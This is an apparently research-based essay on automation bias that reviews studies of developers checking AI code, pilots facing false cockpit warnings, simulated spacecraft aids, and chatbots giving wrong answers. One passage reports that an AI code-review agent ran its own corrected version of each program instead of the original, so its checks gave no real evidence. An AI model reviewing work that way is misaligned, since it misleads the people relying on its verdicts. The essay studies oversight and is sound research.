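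Neither programming experience nor Python expertise predicted who judged the assertions correctly. This seems to conflict with Dissanayake and colleagues' result. One possible explanation is that skilled programmers are better at thinking of inputs to try, which helps more when they can run the code. The difference could also come from the experiments' different tasks and measures of skill, or from one experiment having very few beginners and experts.

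Silent errors are also common outside the laboratory. Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 116 professional developers in Bangladesh for *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, and all but one had accepted AI code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. How well developers understood the code depended on whether they had written it or whether it followed their team's conventions, and seniority didn't predict their understanding.

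### Misjudging AI's effect on one's own work

Developers can also misjudge how much time AI saves them, because they do each task only once, with or without AI, and never see how long it would have taken the other way. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured this in a randomized trial (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). It recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and randomly allowed or forbade AI on each of 246 real tasks.

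The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%. It had actually increased their time by 19%. An essay by one of the participants on domenic.me gives a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 40% for the slowdown, so its size is uncertain, but even the low end contradicts what the developers believed.

The slowdown is probably out of date. METR began a larger experiment with newer tools in August 2025, but more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR (2026) called the results unreliable and thought their absence probably made the speedup look smaller. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside analysis of the data, put the speedup at about 6%. METR thought developers were probably gaining more from AI in early 2026 than a year before,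 but described its data as "only very weak evidence" of how much more (quoted in Birchtree, *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*).

METR's trial measured time rather than how many errors the developers caught. Its result still matters for checking because people often decide how closely to check a tool by how well it seems to be working. In interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held before their experiment, one user described handing work over once the AI was clearly "doing a good job". The developers in METR's trial misjudged how well the tool was working, even though they were experts on their own code.

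### Tools for checking, or suspicion?

Programmers can run the code they are reviewing with little effort and as often as they like. This may protect them from confident AI errors better than any habit of suspicion, and several results suggest that general suspicion does little to help.

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners, with an average of seven years' experience, as they reviewed code. People had written all the code, but some of it was falsely labelled as AI-written. The reviewers looked at the code labelled as AI-written for longer, by up to 60% for the more complex pieces, but their eye movements showed no sign of closer reading. The researchers didn't measure how many faults the reviewers found, so the extra time may still have helped.

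Suspicion can also fade quickly. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came straight after a visible failure, but in 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but the difference remained after the researchers accounted for differences in task difficulty.

Access to tools is not enough either. These participants could run any example they wanted and still missed most of the silent defects, and OpenAI's contractors could run code too. A test of the folder function shows how it handles two dots in a path only if someone thinks to include them.

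AI reviewers can misuse the same tools. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), a coding agent reviewed 300 short programs with permission to run them. It accepted none of the 157 faulty programs but rejected 26 of the 143 correct ones, or 18%. The agent used commands in 171 reviews, but in 168 of these it first replaced the program with its own corrected version and ran only that, which gave no evidence about whether the original worked.

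The claim that programmers' strength lies in their tools therefore holds best for errors that existing tests cover. To catch a silent error, someone has to suspect a particular weakness and choose an input that would expose it. This takes a more specific skill than general wariness. Security training plausibly teaches that skill, since much of the training is about how programs break. Careful reading probably helps too. In the survey by Latif and colleagues, developers who said they read AI code carefully also reported accepting fewer bugs, though this is only a correlation between survey answers.

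### When AI writes the tests

AI increasingly writes the tests as well, which weakens the case for relying on tools. Running a test shows what the code does with a given input, but the expected answer is only as good as the test author's understanding of the task. Suppose a shop offers a discount on orders of $100 or more, and a model interprets this as more than $100. Its code charges full price for an order of exactly $100, and its test lists full price as the expected answer, so the incorrect code passes.

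Tests are usually shorter than the code, so a programmer could review them instead, but Kaufman and Murali found that programmers missed half of the wrong assertions (the parts of a test that hold the expected answer). If an AI wrote 1,000 assertions and 5% were wrong, reviewers would catch about 25 of the 50 errors and reject about 248 good assertions, at the rates in their experiment.

Programmers can also have other AI models check the work. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) tested AI agents on 265 code changes that each introduced a known security flaw. Claude Opus 5.5 found 74% of the flaws, Grok 4.6 found 78%, and at least one agent found 91%. Different models therefore miss partly different flaws, and a second model adds some independent checking.

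A second model is less useful for catching errors that depend on a requirement it has never seen. In the small experiments of *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), an AI reviewer found all five textbook bugs every time. For bugs it could recognise only by knowing what the code was meant to do, detection ranged from 0% to 100%. In one case, all five reviews objected to a harmless-looking assumption about sorting and missed the real error, a wrong method of calculation.

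AI reviews can narrow what people look for. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) describes a controlled experiment with 29 professional developers. Those who started from an AI review concentrated on the code it had flagged. They found more minor problems than those who worked without one, but not a larger number of serious ones.

Many code changes written by AI agents may now get no human review. According to *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), AI agents were the only recorded reviewers for 58% of the agent-written changes that had any review. People may have read some of these changes without leaving a comment.

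A programmer can keep a test independent by writing down the expected answers to a few awkward cases before looking at the AI's code. In the shop example, one such case is an order of exactly $100. But people may get worse at this if AI does most of their programming. *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026) reports an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who had used AI scored 17% lower on a later test of their skills and had not finished their work significantly faster.

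## Airline pilots and false cockpit warnings

Serious equipment failures are so rare in airline flying that some pilots never meet one outside a simulator. Airlines therefore have crews spend several hours, once or twice a year, in a full-size copy of their own cockpit while an instructor simulates failures such as an engine fire or a blocked airspeed sensor. The crew deal with each problem, and the instructor then goes through what they noticed, what they missed and what they should have done. Because the instructor planted the failures, the crew learn what was actually wrong the same day.

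Pilots also check each other. One flies while the other monitors the instruments and speaks up if something looks wrong. Airlines teach this as part of crew resource management, which Shively, Lachter and colleagues describe as applying knowledge of human factors so that a team uses everything available to it, including each member's opinion. The industry developed it after several accidents in which the crew was at fault.

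Checking is easy in an airliner because it typically has three airspeed displays with separate sensors. If the captain's shows 180 knots and the other two show 250, the captain's is probably wrong. Pilots also have a strong reason to get it right, since their own lives are at risk. With valid cues, quick feedback, planted errors and easy independent checks, they should be very good at catching a confident machine error.

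### A fire that only the computer reported

In the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues tested how pilots respond to a false cockpit warning, with support from NASA. About two dozen professional pilots, all used to highly automated cockpits, flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco. During the flight, the screen that shows engine data and warnings displayed a false engine fire message, which no other cockpit indicator supported. According to Aviation Today, a trade publication, the researchers had reminded the pilots during preparation that five other signs of an engine fire were available.

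All the pilots shut the engine down. Yet in a questionnaire afterwards, they said the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

When pilots described their decision, they also tended to remember other signs of fire that had confirmed the message, although no such signs had existed. The researchers called this phantom memory. It is a problem for debriefing, because a pilot who remembers finding confirmation has no reason to check differently next time. An instructor who has a recording of the instruments can replay it to show the pilot that these signs were absent.

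The phantom memories suggest that the pilots were not knowingly playing safe when they shut down the engine. They seem to have believed that the other evidence was there, and they thought that shutting down on the message alone was the riskier choice. Acting on any fire warning may still be sensible, because an airliner can fly safely with one engine off and a real fire can destroy it, but checking the other indicators takes seconds.

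Pilots' training may have contributed. If a fire warning in the simulator nearly always comes with a fire, pilots can learn to treat the warning alone as enough evidence of a fire. Their practice would then cover only part of what can happen in the air, which is case C in Hogarth's scheme.

Mosier had seen a similar effect in an earlier simulation, in which an automated checklist gave pilots wrong advice during an engine fire. According to Aviation Today, 75% of crews with the automated equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of those with paper checklists.

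### Pilots who felt accountable

The researchers also tried to make some of the pilots feel more accountable for how they used the automation, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whichever group they were in, were more likely to check the automation against other information and less likely to make errors. Since all the pilots had followed the false fire message, the difference in errors must have come from other events in the flights.

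In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996), the same team reported a similar pattern in two groups of participants. People who saw themselves as accountable for their accuracy or performance were significantly less prone to automation bias in a simulated cockpit.

The pilots' result is weak evidence that organisations should hold checkers accountable. It came from an analysis the researchers did after seeing the data, and careful people may both feel more accountable and check more. The part of the experiment that could have shown cause and effect found no effect. An airline may do better to hire people who already feel accountable, or to build up that feeling over years, than to announce that it will ask questions afterwards.

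### What an automated aid adds and takes away

Researchers need to compare people with and without an aid to find out how it affects overall performance. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes such an experiment with 80 undergraduates. Each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes, using a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. The students had to press a particular button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on the map.

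Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told them the gauges and map were always right but the aid could be wrong. The aid failed to announce six out of 100 events and gave a false instruction on another six.

| Events | Average handled correctly with the aid | Average handled correctly without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid announced correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
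| 6 that the aid did not announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a false instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed 3.92 of the six false instructions, which is a catch rate of about 35%. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six. (The report doesn't give the unaided students' score on those six events separately, but 6.0 is what remains of their total.)

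The aid still improved performance overall. It led to about 11 more correct responses on the events it announced properly and about six fewer on the events it got wrong. It was worth having unless the mistakes it caused were, on average, more than about 1.8 times as harmful as the ones it prevented. In a cockpit they might be, because an aid could prevent many minor mistakes but cause a disaster.

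The aid was right 94% of the time, both in announcing events and in giving instructions, but the students guessed about 82%. Since they underestimated its accuracy and still did what it said, too much faith in the aid doesn't explain their errors. Students who thought the aid failed more often tended to make fewer errors. (One sentence in the study's report has this backwards, but its correlations are clear.) Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges made more errors of both kinds, which fits the findings on accountability.

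### Adding a second person

A second pilot ought to help, because either of the two might notice that the gauges contradict the aid. Skitka tested this with 144 more students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, one student flew and pressed the buttons. The other helped watch the gauges and map while doing multiplication problems that stood in for a co-pilot's other work. Half the crews saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid.

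Neither the second person nor the word "Verify" made any significant difference. The effect of what the researchers told the students beforehand was more interesting:

- Students who heard that they *could* check the aid against the gauges and map followed 3.84 of its six false instructions.
- Students who heard that they *must* check it followed 3.31, which was not a significant improvement.
- Students who also heard that people tend to rely too much on such aids, what errors this causes and how to avoid them followed 2.59.

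The explanation raised the catch rate from 36% to 57%, which somewhat supports the AI Act's requirement that overseers be aware of automation bias. However, the students' gauges were always right, so checking was easy once they decided to do it. The explanation also didn't reduce omission errors. Students missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events regardless of what they had been told, perhaps because there was no instruction to give them something to check.

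These students had no crew training, but Mosier's team also tested two-pilot professional crews and found that the bias persisted. Some of these pilots had phantom memories too. Two crews left the engine running, and both knew and reported that there was no other sign of fire. The experiment didn't include pilots flying alone, so it can't show whether the second pilot helped a little or not at all.

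Sharing a task can make people less vigilant. In a 1980s experiment that Skitka cites, people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors at spotting brief flashes on a screen as they did alone. Two pilots may be no safer than one if each assumes the other is watching the gauges.

### Flying by hand and working out what is wrong

A pilot who catches a false reading still has to know how to respond. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 active Boeing 747-400 pilots with an average of nearly 18,000 flying hours. The pilots flew a simulator with different amounts of automation. A second pilot, working for the researchers, did tasks on request but gave no advice and pointed out no problems.

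The pilots had kept most of their manual flying skills, though only two of the 16 ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows the pilot how to move the controls) switched off. When they flew this way during arrivals, they went off course on one of 48 assignments. They strayed from the assigned speed on seven and from the assigned altitude on five.

The pilots did worse when they had to keep track of the flight in their heads. Without the computer that normally handles navigation, four set the wrong final course to the runway and three descended below the minimum permitted altitude. Only one completed the whole exercise without a significant navigation error.

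The researchers then secretly turned off the system that warns of faulty instruments and created three faults. The altimeter lagged behind the true altitude, the heading indicator drifted, and finally every airspeed display went wrong at once.

| | Altimeter | Heading | Airspeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said something was wrong | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Cross-checked other instruments | 69% | 63% | 94% |
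| Diagnosed the fault | 81% | 56% | 94% |
| Got into trouble | 75% left their assigned altitude | 38% left their assigned heading | 94% set off the stall warning |

These pilots noticed nearly all of the errors, but in far fewer cases did they work out what was wrong before it did any harm. Casner told Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots' Performance* (2014) that pilots had "pretty good awareness of problems" but were not so good at troubleshooting, which airlines were not really teaching. The distinction matters for any measure of oversight, because noticing that an output looks odd doesn't help if the checker acts on it anyway.

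All five pilots who did not cross-check the altimeter left their altitude, but so did seven of the 11 who checked it, so looking at the right instrument was not enough. Eye-tracking research by Nadine Sarter and colleagues similarly found that pilots often failed to grasp that the automation had changed mode, even when they had looked at the display that showed the change.

Pilots whose airlines at least sometimes gave them practice with puzzling instrument readings did no better on any of the three faults. Casner and colleagues suggested that this practice may cover only a few familiar failures. A pilot can become very good at handling those failures without getting better at diagnosing a new one.

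The researchers also asked pilots about every two minutes whether their minds were on the flight. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings when the airspeed displays failed (0.76). Casner and colleagues thought that pilots who stop following what the automation is doing gradually lose the ability to do it themselves. That is plausible and consistent with a 1971 study in which pilots who had not flown for four months kept their hand-eye skills but lost much of their grasp of procedures. But Casner's pilots took the test only once, so the results can't show whether their skills had declined, and some people may be more distractible than others.

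### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of an Air France Airbus A330 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The false airspeed readings lasted only about a minute, but the autopilot disconnected, and the crew had to fly by hand at high altitude with readings they could not trust. The pilot at the controls raised the nose. The aircraft climbed, then stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. It fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board.

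The French accident investigators described a second misleading signal, from the flight director. Its guidance bars disappeared and reappeared several times, and for part of the time they indicated that the pilot should raise the nose, although recovering from a stall requires lowering it. The investigators thought this might have encouraged him to keep pulling back. The crew never switched off the flight directors, although the procedure for unreliable airspeed included this step. Meanwhile, the stall warning, which was correct, sounded for nearly a minute without either pilot mentioning it.

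In Casner's simulator experiment, the flight director was right when the altimeter failed, but three quarters of the pilots disregarded it and followed the faulty altimeter. On Air France 447, over the Atlantic, the flight director was misleading. Pilots therefore can't rely on always trusting or always ignoring the flight director, and have to work out which instruments are still reliable.

*Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* treats the crash as an example of skills fading because of automation. It quotes the investigators, who listed among the causes "the absence of any training, at high altitude, in manual aeroplane handling". That is a slightly different problem from fading, since the crew could hardly have lost a skill that nobody had taught them. Regular practice maintains existing skills, but it doesn't help much with situations that training left out.

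### Practising for surprises

If pilots know which failure is coming, they can practise the response without having to recognise the problem. In 2018, Annemarie Landman and colleagues tested whether less predictable training works better. Two groups of ten pilots practised the same responses to control problems in a simulator, but one group trained with more variety and less warning. That group did better in a later surprise test, where the pilots had to apply what they had learned to a new situation.

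This is only one small experiment, and it tested how pilots controlled an aircraft rather than whether they spotted a false warning. But it fits Hogarth's account of learning. Although no simulator can include every failure, varied practice brings training closer to real flying and makes pilots practise the step that Casner's pilots found hard.

Since 2019, US airlines have had to give pilots simulator practice in recovering from a full stall and flying by hand with unreliable airspeed readings. European rules require training in preventing and recovering from such situations, including how to cope with surprise. They also let airlines replace some routine checks with "evidence-based training", which uses a wider range of problems and assesses general abilities such as problem solving. The international airline association, IATA, now recommends regular manual flying. In a booklet for pilots,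 the Australian regulator calls for training that takes account of what automation does well and badly (CASA, 2021).

Most of this training prepares pilots for automation that shuts off or an instrument that plainly fails. A system that keeps running but is wrong, like the one that reported the engine fire, is a harder case. An instructor could prepare pilots for it by mixing false warnings with real ones. But pilots who have met many false warnings may hesitate over a real fire, so the instructor would have to score how often they doubt real warnings as well as how often they catch false ones.

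### How far this applies to AI

Many people who write about AI draw on aviation. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, takes lessons for AI from Airbus and Boeing cockpits. *Flight rules for clinical AI*, a 2026 paper, applies lessons from aviation to AI in medicine and notes that aviation took decades to accept that safety required investment in people as well as technology.

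The biggest difference between pilots and people using AI is that pilots have independent instruments. The pilots who saw the false fire message had five other indicators to check, and the students had gauges that were never wrong. Someone reading an AI summary of a sixty-page contract can check it only by going back to the contract, which may take almost as long as writing the summary. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice in an unfamiliar field may have nothing to compare it with. Asking the same model again provides much less of an independent check than a second altimeter does.

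The cockpit results are therefore probably optimistic, because people who follow about two thirds of false instructions with a reliable gauge in front of them are unlikely to do better without one. But pilots have to act quickly while doing several other things. Someone reading AI text can often take an hour over it, and with more time people might avoid some of the errors seen in these experiments.

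Unlike a warning light, AI text also usually comes with reasons. Some cockpit research has dealt with advice of this kind. In 1994, Layton, Smith and McCoy studied pilots using a flight-planning tool and found that an early suggestion from the computer swayed them even when it was poor. In 2015, Dorneich and colleagues tested an information system for pilots that could explain its recommendations. Explanations affected how much the pilots trusted the system but not the quality of their decisions. When the system's information was poor, pilots trusted it more if it included explanations. A chatbot that gives fluent reasons for a wrong answer could have the same effect.

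Pilots can also learn how their equipment is likely to fail. The aviation researcher Charles Billings argued in 1996 that airlines should teach pilots how the automation works as well as how to operate it, because a pilot who doesn't know how it normally works will struggle to notice a subtle failure. Pilots can read in an aircraft's manual what happens when an airspeed sensor freezes, but users of a language model have no list of the questions it will get wrong, and what they learn from experience may no longer hold after the next update.

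The research on fading skills may apply more directly. *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, a 2024 paper, extends an argument about autopilots to AI assistants, and there are two separate risks in its title. An experienced lawyer or programmer who starts using AI is in a similar position to Casner's pilots, who had all learned to fly by hand before automation took over most of the work. Casner and colleagues warned that their reassuring results on hand-flying depended on that early training and might not hold for pilots who got less of it. Someone who has used AI since the first week of a job may never have acquired the skill to check its output.

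## Training people by letting them see the machine fail

People who have never seen an AI system fail have little reason to check its output and no practice at catching its mistakes. An employer could address both problems by planting AI errors in training exercises, as airlines plant failures in simulators, and then telling trainees which ones they missed.

In their well-known research review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that automation complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices. They found that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions".

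However, training can make an error rarer without eliminating it. Skitka's students followed about a third fewer false instructions after hearing about automation bias and how to avoid it. Manzey's own group in Berlin was also testing a different kind of training, in which people saw the machine fail. It worked better than the review's wording suggests.

### A simulated spacecraft

The Berlin group used a computer simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system, which normally keeps oxygen, pressure and other cabin conditions within safe limits by itself. The participant supervises the system with help from an automated aid. A typical fault goes like this:

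1. Something breaks, such as a valve or a sensor, and a red alarm comes on.
2. The aid displays a diagnosis and a recommended repair.
3. The participant can check the diagnosis against raw data, including tank levels, gas flows and graphs of recent readings. Each item stays hidden until the participant clicks on it, and disappears again after ten seconds.
4. The participant accepts or rejects the diagnosis. A repair takes a minute, during which the participant has to control the faulty part by hand. If the diagnosis was wrong, the repair doesn't work.

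Participants also have to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appears. These extra tasks matter because complacency arises when several tasks compete for a person's attention, as Parasuraman and Manzey found.

The raw data are always enough to expose a wrong diagnosis. Participants have to click to see any of the data, so the researchers know what each person looked at before deciding.

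### Practising with missed alarms

In one of the group's early experiments, some participants saw the aid give wrong diagnoses while they were learning to use it, and others were only told that it could fail. Those who had seen the errors later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, but they didn't look at the raw data any more often while the aid was reporting that all was well.

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) describes that result and a companion experiment in which people practised with missed alarms instead. The researchers recruited 24 engineering students and analysed the results of 23. The students spent a four-hour session learning to find and manage faults by hand. In a second session they learned to use the aid, and the researchers warned all of them that it could fail and told them to cross-check it.

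For half the students, the aid missed two of the ten faults during this training. The students wrote down every fault they noticed, and the experimenter regularly told them how well they had done. For the other half, the aid worked perfectly throughout training.

The test lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid raised no alarm for the tenth and thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth.

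| What the aid did | Students who made the error after practice with missed alarms | Students who made the error after only a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a fault for the first time | 18% | 80% |
| Missed a fault for the second time | 18% | 22% |
| Gave a wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

Practice greatly reduced omission errors when the aid first missed a fault. Students who had practised also looked at the raw data more often when no alarm was on, about 19 clicks a minute compared with 14. But they were no better at catching the wrong diagnosis. With about a dozen people in each group, the experiment could have failed to detect a moderate improvement there, but one as large as the effect on missed alarms seems unlikely.

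By the second missed alarm, the students who had received only a warning had almost caught up. Bahner and colleagues thought they had learned from the first one to watch more closely. If so, people can learn this on the job, but planted failures let them learn it before a mistake does any harm.

The two experiments suggest that people learn to look for the kind of failure they have experienced. Practice with wrong diagnoses made them check diagnoses, and practice with missed alarms made them watch for faults the aid had not reported. Bahner and colleagues saw this as an advantage because people who distrust only the unreliable part of a system can still benefit from the rest. They recommended that training include failures of every function.

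Showing trainees each way an aid can fail is practical when the aid does only two things. But a chatbot that summarises reports can invent a figure, leave out an important exception or attribute a view to the wrong person, and nobody has a complete list of its possible errors. Practice at spotting invented figures may not make someone better at noticing omissions.

### Seeing one wrong diagnosis

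Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, tested whether seeing an automated aid make one wrong diagnosis helps people catch another. The 88 participants, again engineering students, spent about four hours learning to diagnose and manage seven faults without the aid. On another day they took a test, and only those who passed went on to the experiment. The researchers told everyone that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them always to cross-check it.

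For half the students, the aid's first diagnosis of the session was wrong. All the students then saw either five or twenty correct diagnoses in a row, followed by a wrong one.

| Correct diagnoses before the final, wrong one | Accepted it, having never seen the aid fail | Accepted it, having seen the aid fail once |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 (20.4%) | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

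Seeing one failure was therefore associated with an increase in the catch rate from about 80% to about 95%. Everyone had received the same warning, so the difference came from the experience. The size of the effect is uncertain because it depends on nine people in one group and two in the other. Reichenbach and colleagues reported a significant difference (p < 0.03), but an exact test, which suits small numbers better, gives p ≈ 0.05.

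A longer run of correct diagnoses did not make people more likely to accept the wrong one. Among students who had never seen a failure, fewer accepted the wrong diagnosis after twenty correct ones than after five, although the difference was not significant. This is surprising if complacency grows with every correct output, but two hours may be too short for complacency to develop.

The effect of the early failure lasted for the whole session. Students' trust in the aid fell sharply and took about twenty correct diagnoses to recover, but their checking stayed thorough even as their trust returned. In the groups that saw twenty correct diagnoses, students who had met an early failure looked at 97% of the relevant data on average, compared with 92% for the others. The extra checking didn't make them take significantly longer to decide.

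This seems to conflict with the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, in which programmers caught only one of 11 silent defects after seeing a visible failure and then a single correct task. The results may differ because the programmers saw one kind of failure and then had to catch another, while the Berlin students met the same kind twice. Neither experiment shows what people would do a month later.

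The students in 2010 were also much better at catching wrong diagnoses than those in 2008, even when they had never seen the aid fail. About 20% of them accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with 74% in the earlier experiment. One reason may be that everyone in the 2010 experiment had passed a test of diagnosing faults by hand. If that explains most of the gap, skill at the underlying job mattered more than having seen the machine fail. But the experiments differed in other ways, and neither was designed to test this.

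### Three ways to accept a wrong diagnosis

Eleven of the 88 students accepted the final, wrong diagnosis. The simulation stopped as soon as they did, and the researchers asked what they had looked at and what it had shown. Comparing the answers with the record of clicks revealed three kinds of mistake:

- Six students had not opened all the data they needed.
- Four had opened all of it but could not correctly say what they had seen. Three of them said that the nitrogen flow was normal, when it was actually much lower and pointed to a different fault.
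- One had opened all the data, correctly reported that it contradicted the aid, and accepted the diagnosis anyway. This student could not give a clear reason.

Reichenbach and colleagues called the second kind "looking but not seeing". They thought these students kept checking but had stopped paying attention to what the checks showed. The students may instead have seen the low reading and later misremembered it to fit their decision, like the pilots who remembered signs of a fire that never existed. Questions asked afterwards can't fully distinguish between these explanations. Inattention was much rarer among the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis, of whom only four could not recall all the data they had checked.

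Requiring staff to open the source document before approving an AI summary would prevent only the first kind of mistake. To prevent the second, an employer could ask staff to write down the key figure from the source before seeing the AI's version. Someone who knows the evidence contradicts the machine but still accepts its answer may need more authority or confidence to disagree. The experiment included only 11 errors, so it can't show how common each kind is in general.

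### Wrong answers from a chatbot

The Berlin students could check the aid against instruments, but people who ask a chatbot a question can often check the answer only against their own reasoning. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) studied people in that position. They call it "cognitive surrender" when someone adopts an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of working one out. The term doesn't cover using a calculator for a single step, such as a long division, while continuing to think about the problem.

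Participants answered seven puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem, each with a tempting wrong answer. A chatbot using OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared beside the puzzle, and people could consult it or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, always with a short explanation.

The first experiment took place in a university laboratory, where 121 people worked without the chatbot and 238 had access to it. Another experiment tested the effect of payment and feedback on 450 people online. Just over half of them earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and found out right after each puzzle whether they had solved it. Everyone in this experiment also worked on one puzzle without the chatbot.

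| Share of puzzles answered correctly | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Online, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Online, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

These figures include puzzles on which people had access to the chatbot but didn't use it. In the laboratory, participants consulted it on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they accepted 80% of its wrong answers and 93% of its right ones, a catch rate of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 7%. People with access to the chatbot were more confident in their answers overall (77%, compared with 65%), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

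Pilots have to deal with a false warning quickly, but removing a deadline does not by itself make people check a machine's answers. In a further experiment with 485 people, those with 30 seconds for each puzzle accepted 72% of the wrong answers the chatbot gave them, while those with no time limit accepted 75%.

Payment and feedback together raised the catch rate from 20% to 42%. The false-alarm rate fell from about 12% to 8%, so participants had not simply become more suspicious. At these rates, someone checking 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, would catch 21 errors instead of 10 and reject 74 good answers instead of 118. The gain might differ in practice, because people may behave differently when errors are that rare.

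Much of the improvement may have come from thinking harder about the puzzles, because payment and feedback also raised accuracy by about 22 percentage points when participants had no chatbot to distrust. Nave told Wharton Executive Education (2026) that the goal is for people to benefit from AI when it is correct and not lose when it is wrong. Even with payment and feedback, participants were about 19 points less accurate with a wrong chatbot than with none.

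Shaw and Nave did not test payment and feedback separately. Capraro, Marcoccia and Quattrociocchi offered people money for answering questions about visual details in films with help from a model that was usually wrong. According to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, the money raised accuracy from 9% to 16%, still below the 27% that people achieved without AI. This hints that feedback was important in Shaw and Nave's experiment. But payment may have helped more there, because thinking harder can help people solve a puzzle but can't tell them the colour of a uniform they don't remember.

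The term "cognitive surrender" also somewhat overstates the evidence. The accuracy figures show that people adopted wrong answers, but not that they had stopped thinking. Some may have read the explanation carefully and found it convincing. In Berlin, where the researchers could see what people had checked, five of the 11 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened all the information they needed to reject it.

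### An assistant that is always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of feedback from that of seeing errors. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic. They then discussed five of them with an AI assistant, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again.

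The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it always argued for the right answer in some groups and always for the wrong answer in others. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant's original answer. How often participants then changed their minds shows what they had learned from the first four.

In the first two experiments, with 123 and 128 psychology students, the final question was one the participant had felt unsure about. In a third, with 420 students, it was the question the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the assistant was always wrong about it.

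| Final question | Feedback after each conversation? | Persuaded after four right answers | Persuaded after four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Participant unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Participant confident and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Participant confident and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

Seeing the assistant argue for four wrong answers made people more resistant to it only if they learned that the answers were wrong. Without feedback, its record made no significant difference. (The 10-point gap in the last row could easily be chance.)

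Participants without feedback had noticed some of the errors. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when the assistant disagreed with them, it persuaded them 81% of the time when it was right but only 48% of the time when it was wrong. Yet nobody told them they had been right to resist, and they went on to trust it as much as a reliable assistant. Training that uses planted failures therefore has to give people the correct answers. Using a flawed system for a long time without feedback may teach them very little.

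Some students in the third experiment saw only a one-line message stating the assistant's answer. On the final question, the message persuaded them 17% of the time, compared with 42% for a conversation. Training people on wrong answers without arguments may therefore be too easy if the real system will also give arguments for them.

Even with feedback, participants learned more about whether to trust the assistant in general than about which of its answers to trust. In the first experiment, the assistant answered the final question correctly for about half of the participants. Across all groups, it persuaded them 76% of the time when it was right and 82% when it was wrong, but the difference was not significant. Participants answered 51% of these questions correctly before the conversation and 47% afterwards.

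General distrust is sensible when an assistant is always wrong, but if a normally reliable system makes a few planted errors, it would lead people to reject good answers. Shaw and Nave's participants avoided this, perhaps because they could work out many of the puzzles themselves.

Prior knowledge also mattered in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. Across all the experiments combined, participants who had been 50% confident in their own answer were about as easy to persuade of a wrong answer as of a right one. Among those who had been 90% confident, the assistant succeeded about 17 percentage points less often when it was wrong. Most of this difference came from people whose original answer was correct. The researchers had not planned this analysis, but it suggests that knowing the subject helps people catch particular errors in a way that learning to distrust the assistant does not.

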